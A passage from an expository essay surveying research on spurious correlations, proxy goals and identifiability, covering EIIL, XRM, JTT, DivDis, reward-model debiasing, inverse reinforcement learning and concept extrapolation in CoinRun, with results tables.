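Lin and colleagues turned both stories into data sets of coloured digits. In each test set, the spurious cue matches the label only 10 percent of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Environment labels | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
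| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Standard training on the intended feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL succeeded on the first data set and failed on the second because it moves the final model away from colour. Standard training and LfF mostly rely on colour and have the opposite problem. Only IRM, which had the true environments, did well on both.

Training accuracy was almost no use as a warning, because three of the methods scored about the same on both training sets. Standard training scored 86.4 percent on one set and 86.3 on the other, LfF scored 76.7 and 76.6, and EIIL scored 72.5 and 74.0. IRM scored 71.4 and 84.9 percent because the environment labels led it to use different features.

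Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test of XRM on four versions of the task, varying which feature was intended and which was the better predictor in training. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are test accuracies.

| Intended feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | Standard training | XRM with group DRO | Best possible with intended feature alone |
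|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 85 | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Colour | 75 | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Shape | 85 | 75 | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Colour | 85 | 75 | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM does better whenever shape is the intended cue, and standard training (ERM) does better whenever colour is. The first two versions have identical training data once the environments are pooled, and so do the last two. Pezeshki and colleagues concede that, with only the training data, "we are at a loss of whether to apply ERM or XRM".

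The pooled data does show which pair of versions is present, so one can choose the method with the better worst-case score across that pair. In the first pair that is XRM, whose lower score is 57 percent, against 37 for standard training. In the second it is standard training, at 67 percent against 40 for XRM. This choice avoids the lowest scores but does not reveal which feature is the intended one.

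There is also no direct way to check the environments that XRM finds. In good environments, the label does not depend on the environment once the value of the intended feature is given. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that testing for this requires already knowing which feature is intended.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that finds the intended feature for every possible source of data, but it leaves room for a method whose inductive bias suits the sources that people meet in practice. Lin and colleagues believe that such biases explain why EIIL, LfF and JTT do well in the cases their designers considered, and they ask researchers to state the biases more openly. For any learning method, someone can construct a data set on which it fails, so I would judge a method by how often its bias is right.

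Other experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that EIIL's effect on accuracy varies a lot. On synthetic data where the intended feature matched the label 80 percent of the time and the spurious cue about 95 percent, EIIL raised average test accuracy from 52.9 to 70.1 percent. When the intended feature matched 90 percent of the time and the spurious cue about 85 percent, EIIL lowered accuracy from 75.4 to 38.4 percent. These results fit what Creager and colleagues found on coloured digits, but they help little in deciding when to apply EIIL, because a user may see that one feature matches the label more often than another without knowing which is spurious.

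The results on real data are just as mixed. One task was to identify land cover from satellite measurements, with training data from everywhere except Africa and test data from Africa. EIIL raised test accuracy from 58.3 to 64.8 percent, and Lin and colleagues conjecture that its reference model had happened to learn the spurious features. Another task was to predict house prices, with training data on houses built up to 1950 and test data on newer ones. EIIL's average squared error on the test data was 0.96, twice that of standard training. This problem could be seen in the training data, where EIIL's error was already six times that of standard training.

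People have enough experience with photographs to say that the background is usually the wrong cue. They have no comparable record of cases similar to a proxy goal that nobody has thought of, so it is harder to say whether a method's bias will suit that goal.

### An assumption that both stories satisfy

Two later papers appear to escape the theorem. The first, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023), concerns graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. It proves the same impossibility with an even simpler example. Suppose the intended part of a graph matches the label 80 percent of the time, while the spurious part matches it 90 percent of the time in one environment and 70 percent in another. In the pooled data, both parts match the label 80 percent of the time, and swapping them leaves the statistics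 of the data unchanged.

To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues assume that whichever part is the better predictor in one environment is the better predictor in all of them. This assumption alone does not resolve the example of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues say it does. If shape is intended, colour is the better predictor in both environments, at 80 and 90 percent against 75 percent for shape. If colour is intended, it is also the better predictor in both, at 85 percent against 80 and 70 percent for shape. Both possibilities satisfy the assumption and produce the same table.

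Their theorem relies mainly on a further condition, which is that the training data must be divided into two parts such that, for a given label, the spurious piece of a graph in one part carries no information about the spurious piece in the other. Whether a division meets this condition depends on which piece is spurious. In practice, Chen and colleagues divide the data according to a reference model's mistakes, so their method also depends on what that model happens to learn.

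Their experiments are still encouraging about the method's bias. It reached 84.3 percent accuracy when the intended part was the better predictor (80 percent against 60). When the spurious part was the better predictor (90 percent against 70), it reached 72.5 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for standard training. But testing the theorem would require two data sets with the same training graphs and opposite intended parts, and no two of their four synthetic data sets form such a pair.

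### Labellers who disagree

The second apparent exception concerns reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to score another model's outputs. Reward models often pick up spurious cues, such as answer length. In October 2025, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues proved in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a learner can recover the non-spurious factors behind human preferences without a *surrogate*. A surrogate is an observed variable, such as answer length, that indicates a spurious factor. "Recover" means that the learned representation contains exactly the same information as the non-spurious factors.

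The setting has several labellers. A text has n underlying factors Z, for instance its accuracy, length and politeness, and the score that labeller k gives it is

R_k = W_k · Z + noise,

where the weights W_k are zero for every factor that labeller k ignores. The proof needs all of the following.

| Assumption | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Each score is a weighted sum of factors | Makes it possible to treat the weights as vectors and rival representations as matrices |
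| The distribution of scores determines the weighted sum behind it | A model that reproduces the scores must also reproduce the weighted sums |
| Some n texts have linearly independent factors | No factor is an exact weighted sum of the others in every text |
| Some n labellers have linearly independent weights | No factor, or mixture of factors, is invisible in everybody's scores |
| Among labellers who use the same factors, the weights do not line up in a special way | Weights cannot cancel by coincidence and so hide that a learned factor is a mixture |
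| The learned weights use no more factors per labeller, and share no more across all labellers, than the true weights do | Keeps the shared factors separate from the rest |
| Every labeller uses every non-spurious factor | No intended factor is missing from the shared set |
| No spurious factor is used by every labeller | No spurious factor gets into the shared set |

The first four assumptions ensure that the learned factors are at worst a reversible linear mixture of the true ones. The next two (the second appears as a constraint in the proof) let a learner separate the factors that all labellers share from the others. For example, one labeller might care about accuracy and length, another about accuracy and politeness, and a third about accuracy and flattery. With enough such labellers, a learner could work out that accuracy is the factor they share.

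None of this shows that the common factor is the intended one. That claim depends on the last two assumptions, which cannot be checked against the scores. If every labeller also preferred longer answers, length would end up in the shared set alongside accuracy. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone used would be indistinguishable from a true one. The opposite error is also possible, since a single labeller who cannot judge whether code is correct would remove correctness from the shared set.

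The result therefore does not contradict Lin and colleagues' theorem, which is about pairs of inputs and labels. The result also relies on a record of who gave each score, which plays much the same role as environment labels in IRM. If someone pooled the scores and discarded the names, the learner would have only the average weights on accuracy, length, politeness and flattery, and nothing would distinguish accuracy from the other three.

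I think using disagreement between labellers is promising, because companies that collect human comparisons could keep this record cheaply. The theorem is still some way from a usable method, though. It needs at least as many labellers as factors, and the proof assumes limits on how many factors each labeller uses. All the paper's experiments give the learner a surrogate, so they do not test this version of the result.

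### Many goals explain the same behaviour

A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is maximising. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the answer is not unique.

One kind of ambiguity is called *representational*. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it could behave in any way. No observation can remove this kind of ambiguity, but the difference in units is harmless.

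Amin and Singh call the other kind *experimental*, and this is the one that resembles a proxy goal. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, is also slightly rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze. Amin and Singh then move the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y and stays there, which shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

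The original CoinRun levels are like the first maze, and levels with the coin elsewhere are like the new ones.

### How varied environments narrow the set

Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. Its choice in any state then shows that no other action would have led to more reward over time, and each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities from one maze form a region, and each additional maze can shrink it.

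A single maze usually leaves a lot of ambiguity about the reward. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the highest reward was 10, even the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and adds that letting a human and an agent act together does not remove it if they only ever share one environment.

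An experimenter who can build any environment needs very few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair. The preferred states advance, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left, and a second tournament finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, and so learns how good the state is relative to those two. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. About 20 environments are enough for 100 states and an error of 1 percent of the range.

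This helps anyone who wants to know what a trained agent is pursuing, because developers can often build whatever test levels they want. But the procedure requires a complete list of the states that might be rewarding, which is available for a maze but not for an agent that works in an office or on the internet. Amin and Singh also call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can change the environment arbitrarily. When the choice of mazes is limited, they recommend picking the next one that would rule out the most remaining reward functions if the agent reacted in the least informative way.

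How training environments differ matters more than how many there are. All the original CoinRun levels together did not separate "reach the coin" from "go right". Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent result for classifiers. If a spurious cue predicts the label equally well in every training environment, no method can tell it from the intended feature, even with environment labels.

### When the agent may be irrational

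People do not act optimally, and neither do most trained agents. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption of optimality. It describes behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The paper shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

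A chess player who loses every game may want to win but choose moves badly, or want to lose and choose moves that achieve it. More generally, if we reverse the sign of an agent's reward function and also make its planner treat every reward as its negative, the two changes cancel. The new reward function and planner predict the same actions as the originals in every environment, so observing the agent in more environments, however varied, can't show which pair is correct.

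Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably distinguish a person's real preferences from their exact opposite, because the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and reversing both adds only a few characters.

Some absurd explanations do even better. One is that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. A realistic account has to add details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make it longer than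 the absurd explanations, though they state this step as a conjecture. The results also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character.

The ambiguity would matter for an AI system that tried to act on a person's behalf. Whatever the system did, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

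Yet people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a system given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data. Ng and colleagues rely on one such assumption, that a factor is intended if every labeller uses it.

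## Do mistakes still reveal cues when models are larger and cues are many?

A reference model can only sort the training data by its mistakes if it makes some, and a large network can learn its training data without error, which leaves the list of mistakes empty. Memorising only some of the exceptions also weakens the method. If the reference model memorises 40 of the 50 exceptions among the 1,000 bird pictures, its list holds only 10. Counting each of those 19 times, as before, gives a total weight of 950 + 40 + 190 = 1,180, and the background still predicts the label for 950 of it, or about 80 percent. A weight of 91 would restore the balance, but nobody can choose it without knowing how many exceptions are missing from the list. That weight would also make ten pictures account for almost half of the second model's training, and the second model could memorise them.

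This can happen even with small networks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained an 18-layer image network on nine data sets. Eight of these had only 800 training images, with 8 exceptions in each minority group. On seven of the nine, the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so there were no training errors to reveal the cue. But its worst-group accuracy on new images in those seven cases was between 1 and 42 percent, because it depended heavily on the cue.

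Stopping the first model's training early, as JTT does, means it still makes some mistakes. But on Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that prior error-based discovery reached 79 percent worst-group accuracy when they stopped the first model at exactly the right moment, and 68 percent otherwise.

Wrong labels cause the opposite problem by making the list of mistakes too long. Suppose 10 percent of the 1,000 labels are wrong, on 95 ordinary pictures and 5 exceptions. A model that uses only the background now makes 140 mistakes: 45 correctly labelled exceptions and 95 labelling errors. Giving each mistake a weight of about 6 makes the background useless as a predictor, as intended. But it also lowers the share of correct labels in the weighted data from 90 to 66 percent, so the bird becomes a weaker predictor for the second model to learn.

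*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled pictures. It also introduces a harsher test, in which up to 60 percent of the labels in the minority groups are wrong and all other labels are clean. At 60 percent, 30 of the 50 exceptions in the 1,000 pictures would have a label that agrees with their background, so they would become evidence for the cue.

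When the cue is known, researchers can use clean examples with group labels to separate exceptions from errors. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such examples to weight the rest of the training data. When up to 40 percent of the labels in that data were wrong, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. The method gave mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero and most correctly labelled minority examples higher weights than majority examples.

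### Keeping the reference model weak

A smaller reference model might not memorise as much as a large one, and two papers from 2020 tried using one on MultiNLI, the benchmark of sentence pairs. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a language model with 4 million parameters as the reference for BERT, which has 110 million. They trained the small model first, froze it, then trained BERT on the sum of the two models' scores for each possible answer. At test time, they used BERT alone.

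With two possible answers, a score of 4 for the correct answer corresponds to a probability of 0.98, which leaves little to learn. If BERT contributes 4 but the small model is confidently wrong and contributes −4, the sum is 0 and the probability is only 0.5, so training keeps pushing BERT to do better on that example. If the small model is confidently right and contributes 4, the probability is 0.98 before BERT has learned anything, so BERT gets almost no training signal from the example.

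Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples on which the small model was most confidently wrong. In 43 percent, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negative word. In another 43 percent, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and the two shared many words. Researchers already knew about both cues, but Sanh and colleagues had given the small model no information about them. The examples also suggested another cue, words with negative sentiment such as "dull".

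BERT's accuracy rose from 27 to 56 percent on test pairs that shared many words although the second sentence did not follow from the first, while its accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 84.5 to 81.4 percent. But the reference model had to be weak. With a 41-million-parameter reference model, BERT scored 97 percent on those misleading pairs but only 3 percent on similar pairs where the second sentence did follow, apparently because it answered "does not follow" almost every time. It scored 28 percent on ordinary test data, worse than guessing among three answers.

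Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limited the data instead of the model. They trained a reference copy of the main model for several passes on a small random sample, such as 2,000 examples, and used its predictions to reweight the data. This raised accuracy on a test of the word-overlap cue from 61.5 to 68.6 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for a method designed around that cue. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, their method scored higher than the one designed around the cue on pairs with different meanings (69.9 against 51.2), but its performance dropped more on ordinary data.

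### Do small models fall for the same cues as large ones?

A weak reference model is only useful if the main model relies on the same cues. Sanh and colleagues' two models both relied on word overlap, though the smaller one relied on it far more. Pezeshki and colleagues warn that different models rely on different spurious correlations. Utama and colleagues reduced this risk by using a copy of the main model as the reference, but some risk remains because the copy is trained on much less data.

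Some cues persist across a wide range of models. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) identified one in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard 50-layer network lost 26.7 percentage points of accuracy. All the other models they tried lost accuracy too, including much larger ones trained on billions of images, although the largest lost only 3 to 5 points. A study of the small network would probably have revealed the watermark, but not how much it affects the large ones.

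More recent evidence is indirect. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models that score answers about images, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate overall, but all three did badly on the hardest new data, and the paper concludes that scale alone does not remove the reliance on shortcuts within a single type of input. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted different kinds of material in the training data of language models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The effects were often detectable in small models and generally grew with model size, but mathematical reasoning appeared only at 546 million parameters and above. By analogy, if exploiting a cue requires an ability that a smaller model lacks, the cue would not appear among that model's mistakes.

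There is also reason to expect small and large models to rely on some of the same spurious features. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier finding that this reliance depends more on the training data than on the training method, and a small model can learn from the same data as a large one.

Researchers have tested this approach from a 4-million-parameter model to a 110-million-parameter one, on a cue they already knew. Using a small model to find the unknown cues of a current frontier model is an extrapolation. A direct test would collect the small model's confident mistakes, work out what they have in common, and check whether the large model fails on new examples of the same kind. Comparing the accuracy of models of different sizes does not show whether they share these failures.

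### Blurring the pictures

Another approach looks for traces of memorisation after the model has already memorised the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that a trained network handles ordinary pictures with one shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but fits each exception separately, and that these separate fits are fragile. The method blurs every training picture and records whether the finished model's prediction changes. It needs no group labels and no decision about when to stop training.

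On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for about 70 percent of the exceptions and only 6 percent of the other pictures. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction had changed, and retrained the network with equal weight on all four parts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when he used the true groups.

Ordinary pictures are so common that they still made up 293 of the 462 pictures the blur flagged. Kumar considers this fairly harmless, since giving an ordinary picture extra weight does less damage than missing an exception. But the false alarms do limit how much the reweighting helps. His figures imply that the background still predicts the label about 78 percent of the time in the reweighted data, down from 95 percent.

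The choice of blur may also depend on knowing the cue. Kumar chose a blur that destroys fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour. It should remove much of the bird and leave the background recognisable, so predictions might change on exceptions simply because the bird is hidden. If the cue were a small watermark, the same blur could remove it and leave the intended object visible, and the method might then flag the wrong pictures. Testing the method on a fine-grained cue would help settle whether memorisation explains the result. So far the evidence comes from one training run on one data set, without a comparison with published methods under the same conditions.

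### When finding the exceptions is not enough

Memorisation also affects the second model. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that perfectly fitting the training data can prevent a model from becoming invariant, even when each training example is labelled with its environment.

In their setting, the label y is 1 or −1 and each input is a list of d numbers,

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise.

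Here μ_c is the direction of the invariant feature, μ_s is the direction of the spurious cue, and θ, which lies between −1 and 1, is the strength of the cue in a given environment. The learner gets examples from two environments, one with θ = 1 and one with another value, and d is larger than the number of examples. It must produce a linear classifier, a list of weights w whose weighted sum with x gives the predicted label by its sign. How well this works in an environment depends on

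⟨w, μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w, μ_s⟩,

where the brackets measure how much the classifier uses each direction. If it uses the spurious direction at least as much as the invariant one, the expression is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the classifier does no better there than guessing.

Wald and colleagues show that, for some strengths of the two signals and large enough d, this happens with at least 99 percent probability to any learned classifier that gets every training example right by some fixed margin, however small. With so many dimensions, the learner's only information about μ_c and μ_s comes from its examples, so its classifier is in effect a weighted sum of those examples. Fitting every example from the first environment requires putting enough weight on those examples, and each one adds some of the cue to the classifier. A classifier that used only μ_c would also fit the training data perfectly,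 but the learner cannot reliably find it.

In the same setting, a method that does not require a perfect fit succeeds. It trains one classifier per environment on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose just the two weights for combining the classifiers. If the cue has strength 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, subtracting the first classifier from twice the second cancels the cue and keeps the invariant feature.

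The theorem concerns linear classifiers and cases where the cue is a stronger signal than the invariant feature. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to other models but do not prove this. They found the same pattern on Waterbirds, using a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. A penalty for unequal error rates on the two backgrounds worked with few features, but stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the inequality by an average of 20 percent however many features there were.

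Delzer and Bender's comparison of repair methods also shows that a correct list can achieve little when exceptions are scarce. They gave four of the five methods, including group DRO, the true group labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on a balanced set. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It edits each picture until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label. The table shows the results averaged over the nine data sets, in percent.

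| | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

DFR did poorly in part because the networks had already memorised most of the balanced sets, which left almost no error to learn from. Its inventors recommend fresh data for this step, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison fair. CFKD had an important advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. Its success is therefore better evidence that a reliable teacher helps than that spurious cues can be discovered without outside information. The study didn't include any method that sorts data by a reference model's mistakes, so its results aren't direct evidence about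 JTT or XRM.

Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the groups with SpRAy, a tool that clusters pictures by which parts influenced the model. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on a face, only 20 percent of the pictures it placed in one minority group belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender, it found no usable groups and often sorted the faces by background colour instead. In tissue images, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. These were probably real cues, though the researchers had not planted them.

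### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Most benchmarks have one known cue, but real data can have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a data set called UrbanCars to study two at once. A model must say whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each picture also has a background and an extra object, such as an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. Each cue matches the car type 95 percent of the time, independently of the other. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, so both cues are misleading in only about 20.

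Suppose a reference model uses only the background. It misclassifies the 5 percent of pictures with a misleading background, and counting each of them 19 times makes the background useless to the second model. But the object still matches the car in 95 percent of the misclassified pictures and 95 percent of the rest. Reweighting has removed the background cue but left the object as predictive as before, so relying on the object is the easiest remaining way to reduce the error.

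The table shows how many percentage points a model's accuracy drops, relative to data like the training set, when one or both cues are misleading. "One pass" and "two passes" refer to how long the reference model trained.

| | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
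| EIIL, one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

After one training pass, the reference model's predictions matched the background in 83 percent of validation pictures and the object in 61 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. A short first stage therefore mainly exposes the background, and a slightly longer one exposes more of the object. In both cases, JTT and EIIL weakened one cue but strengthened the other, even though the researchers used group labels to choose when to stop training the final model. Using correct labels for a single cue also strengthened the other cue.

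All of these methods still did better than standard training when both cues were misleading, so removing one cue helped. Removing a cue does more harm than good mainly if the remaining cue is more likely to fail in use than the one removed, and nobody can tell this in advance when the cues are unknown.

Results were worse at the scale of ImageNet. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured reliance on watermarks, texture and background when they retrained only the last layer of a 50-layer network. JTT made the network slightly more reliant on all three. EIIL reduced one measure of reliance on texture, but it increased reliance on the background and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 5 points. Training the whole network might have given better results, so this is not a full test of either method at that scale.

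Their own method did reduce reliance on several cues together. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. The method trains a separate last layer for each cue, using pictures altered to disrupt that cue, so someone has to list the cues first. Another part of the network sets how much weight each layer gets.

Repeating the search after each repair might uncover cues one at a time. Cues also differ in strength. *MiMu* (2025) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. A weak cue could stay hidden until the stronger ones are removed.

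But a model that combines many cues may make too few mistakes to start the search. If ten independent cues were each right 95 percent of the time, each cue would be wrong on about 50 in 1,000 pictures, but a model that took a majority vote of the cues and broke ties at random would be wrong on only about 1 in 30,000.

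## What if the wrong cue is never wrong in training?

Suppose the background matches the bird in all 1,000 pictures, just as the coin was at the end of every original CoinRun level. With complete correlation like this, a model that uses only the background classifies every picture correctly.

Methods that sort the data by a model's mistakes can't separate the bird from the background here, because both match the label in every picture. JTT's list of misclassified pictures is empty, and EIIL and XRM can't find a split in which the background predicts the label less well than the bird. Even group DRO with correct background labels doesn't help, because two of its four groups are empty. A real network may still get some pictures wrong, perhaps because a lake looks like a field. But the background matches the label in those pictures too, so giving them more weight leaves the cue as useful as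 before.

The missing evidence has to come from outside the labelled training data, and unlabelled pictures are easy to collect. If some of them show a waterbird on land, a model that relies on the bird and a model that relies on the background will classify them differently. This disagreement reveals the ambiguity before anyone has said which answer is right.

### Two heads that must not copy each other

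Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a two-stage method on this idea, called DivDis. The first stage trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. All heads must predict the labels of the training data correctly. On a separate set of unlabelled data from the new conditions, their predictions must be statistically independent of each other. The full objective is

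Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i, the middle sum runs over pairs of heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. L_label is the usual error on the labelled data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions a and b on the unlabelled data,

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's.

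A set of 100 unlabelled pictures might contain 25 of each combination of bird and background. If both heads use the background, they both predict "waterbird" on 50 pictures and "landbird" on the other 50, and the mutual information between their predictions is log 2, or 0.69. If one head switches to using the bird, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs 25 times and the mutual information falls to zero. Both heads still fit the training data perfectly.

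Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximal disagreement because a head can disagree with another on every picture by reversing the other's answers, without learning a new feature. Mutual information penalises a reversed copy as heavily as an exact one. A head that gives the same answer to every unlabelled picture would also be independent of all the others. The last term, L_reg, prevents this by keeping each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, usually that of the training labels.

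The second stage chooses a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, a person labels the few at the top (16 in most experiments), and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. A person can instead choose a head by looking at heat maps of the image regions each one relies on. In one test, every training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the maps showed one head relying on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

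### DivDis beside JTT

Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the training sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. For CelebA they also chose new pairs of label and cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| | Guessing | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth, with lipstick as the cue | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
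| CelebA: rated attractive, with smiling as the cue | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis had unlabelled data from the new conditions and 16 extra labels, which JTT did not, so the table mostly confirms that JTT needs training examples where the cue is wrong. Two other comparisons are fairer. When Lee and colleagues trained two heads without the disagreement term and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0 percent, so the extra labels alone do not explain the gain. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than two simpler methods that trained on 128 labelled examples from the new conditions.

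DivDis does not always beat standard training. On a third CelebA pair, where the label is wavy hair and the spurious cue is high cheekbones, it scored 67.1 percent, below standard training (71.9) and group DRO (83.7).

The unlabelled data in these tests came from benchmarks whose designers knew the cue. The cue was also known in a test on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the cue was a drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. DivDis improved the ranking of patients without drains only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tumour-detection test is closer to the case of an unknown cue, because they used the benchmark's own unlabelled images from a new hospital without balancing them for any particular cue. DivDis reached 90.4 percent accuracy,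 against 86.7 percent for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images.

### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent's goal. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary method from Aligned AI, first learns from the original levels which situations earn a reward. Each example consists of the last two frames of the game, which together show the agent's momentum, and a bar that encodes its action.

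The agent then explores 50 levels where the coin is in a random place, mostly by moving right. It receives no reward there and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations it already has, and produces two candidate reward functions. In the experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

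Armstrong and colleagues used the candidate rewards in two ways. Their "prudent" agent maximises the average of the two rewards, so it tries to earn both. In the other version, a person sees one high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trains on the new levels for another 100,000 time steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

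They tested all agents on 50,000 further levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (percent) |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42 |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70 |

Because agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, the gain over the top row is more informative. It is 3.6 points for the standard agent, 9.9 for the cautious one and 16.2 for the one with human feedback. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right wall, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin.

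The best agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. The paper includes no agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of these misses come from an imperfect reward function and how many from monsters and lava.

The cautious policy works in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then continue to the end of the level. Some other pairs of goals are incompatible. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, could not both follow the wrong bot and visit the spheres in the right order, so averaging the two rewards would not settle what it should do.

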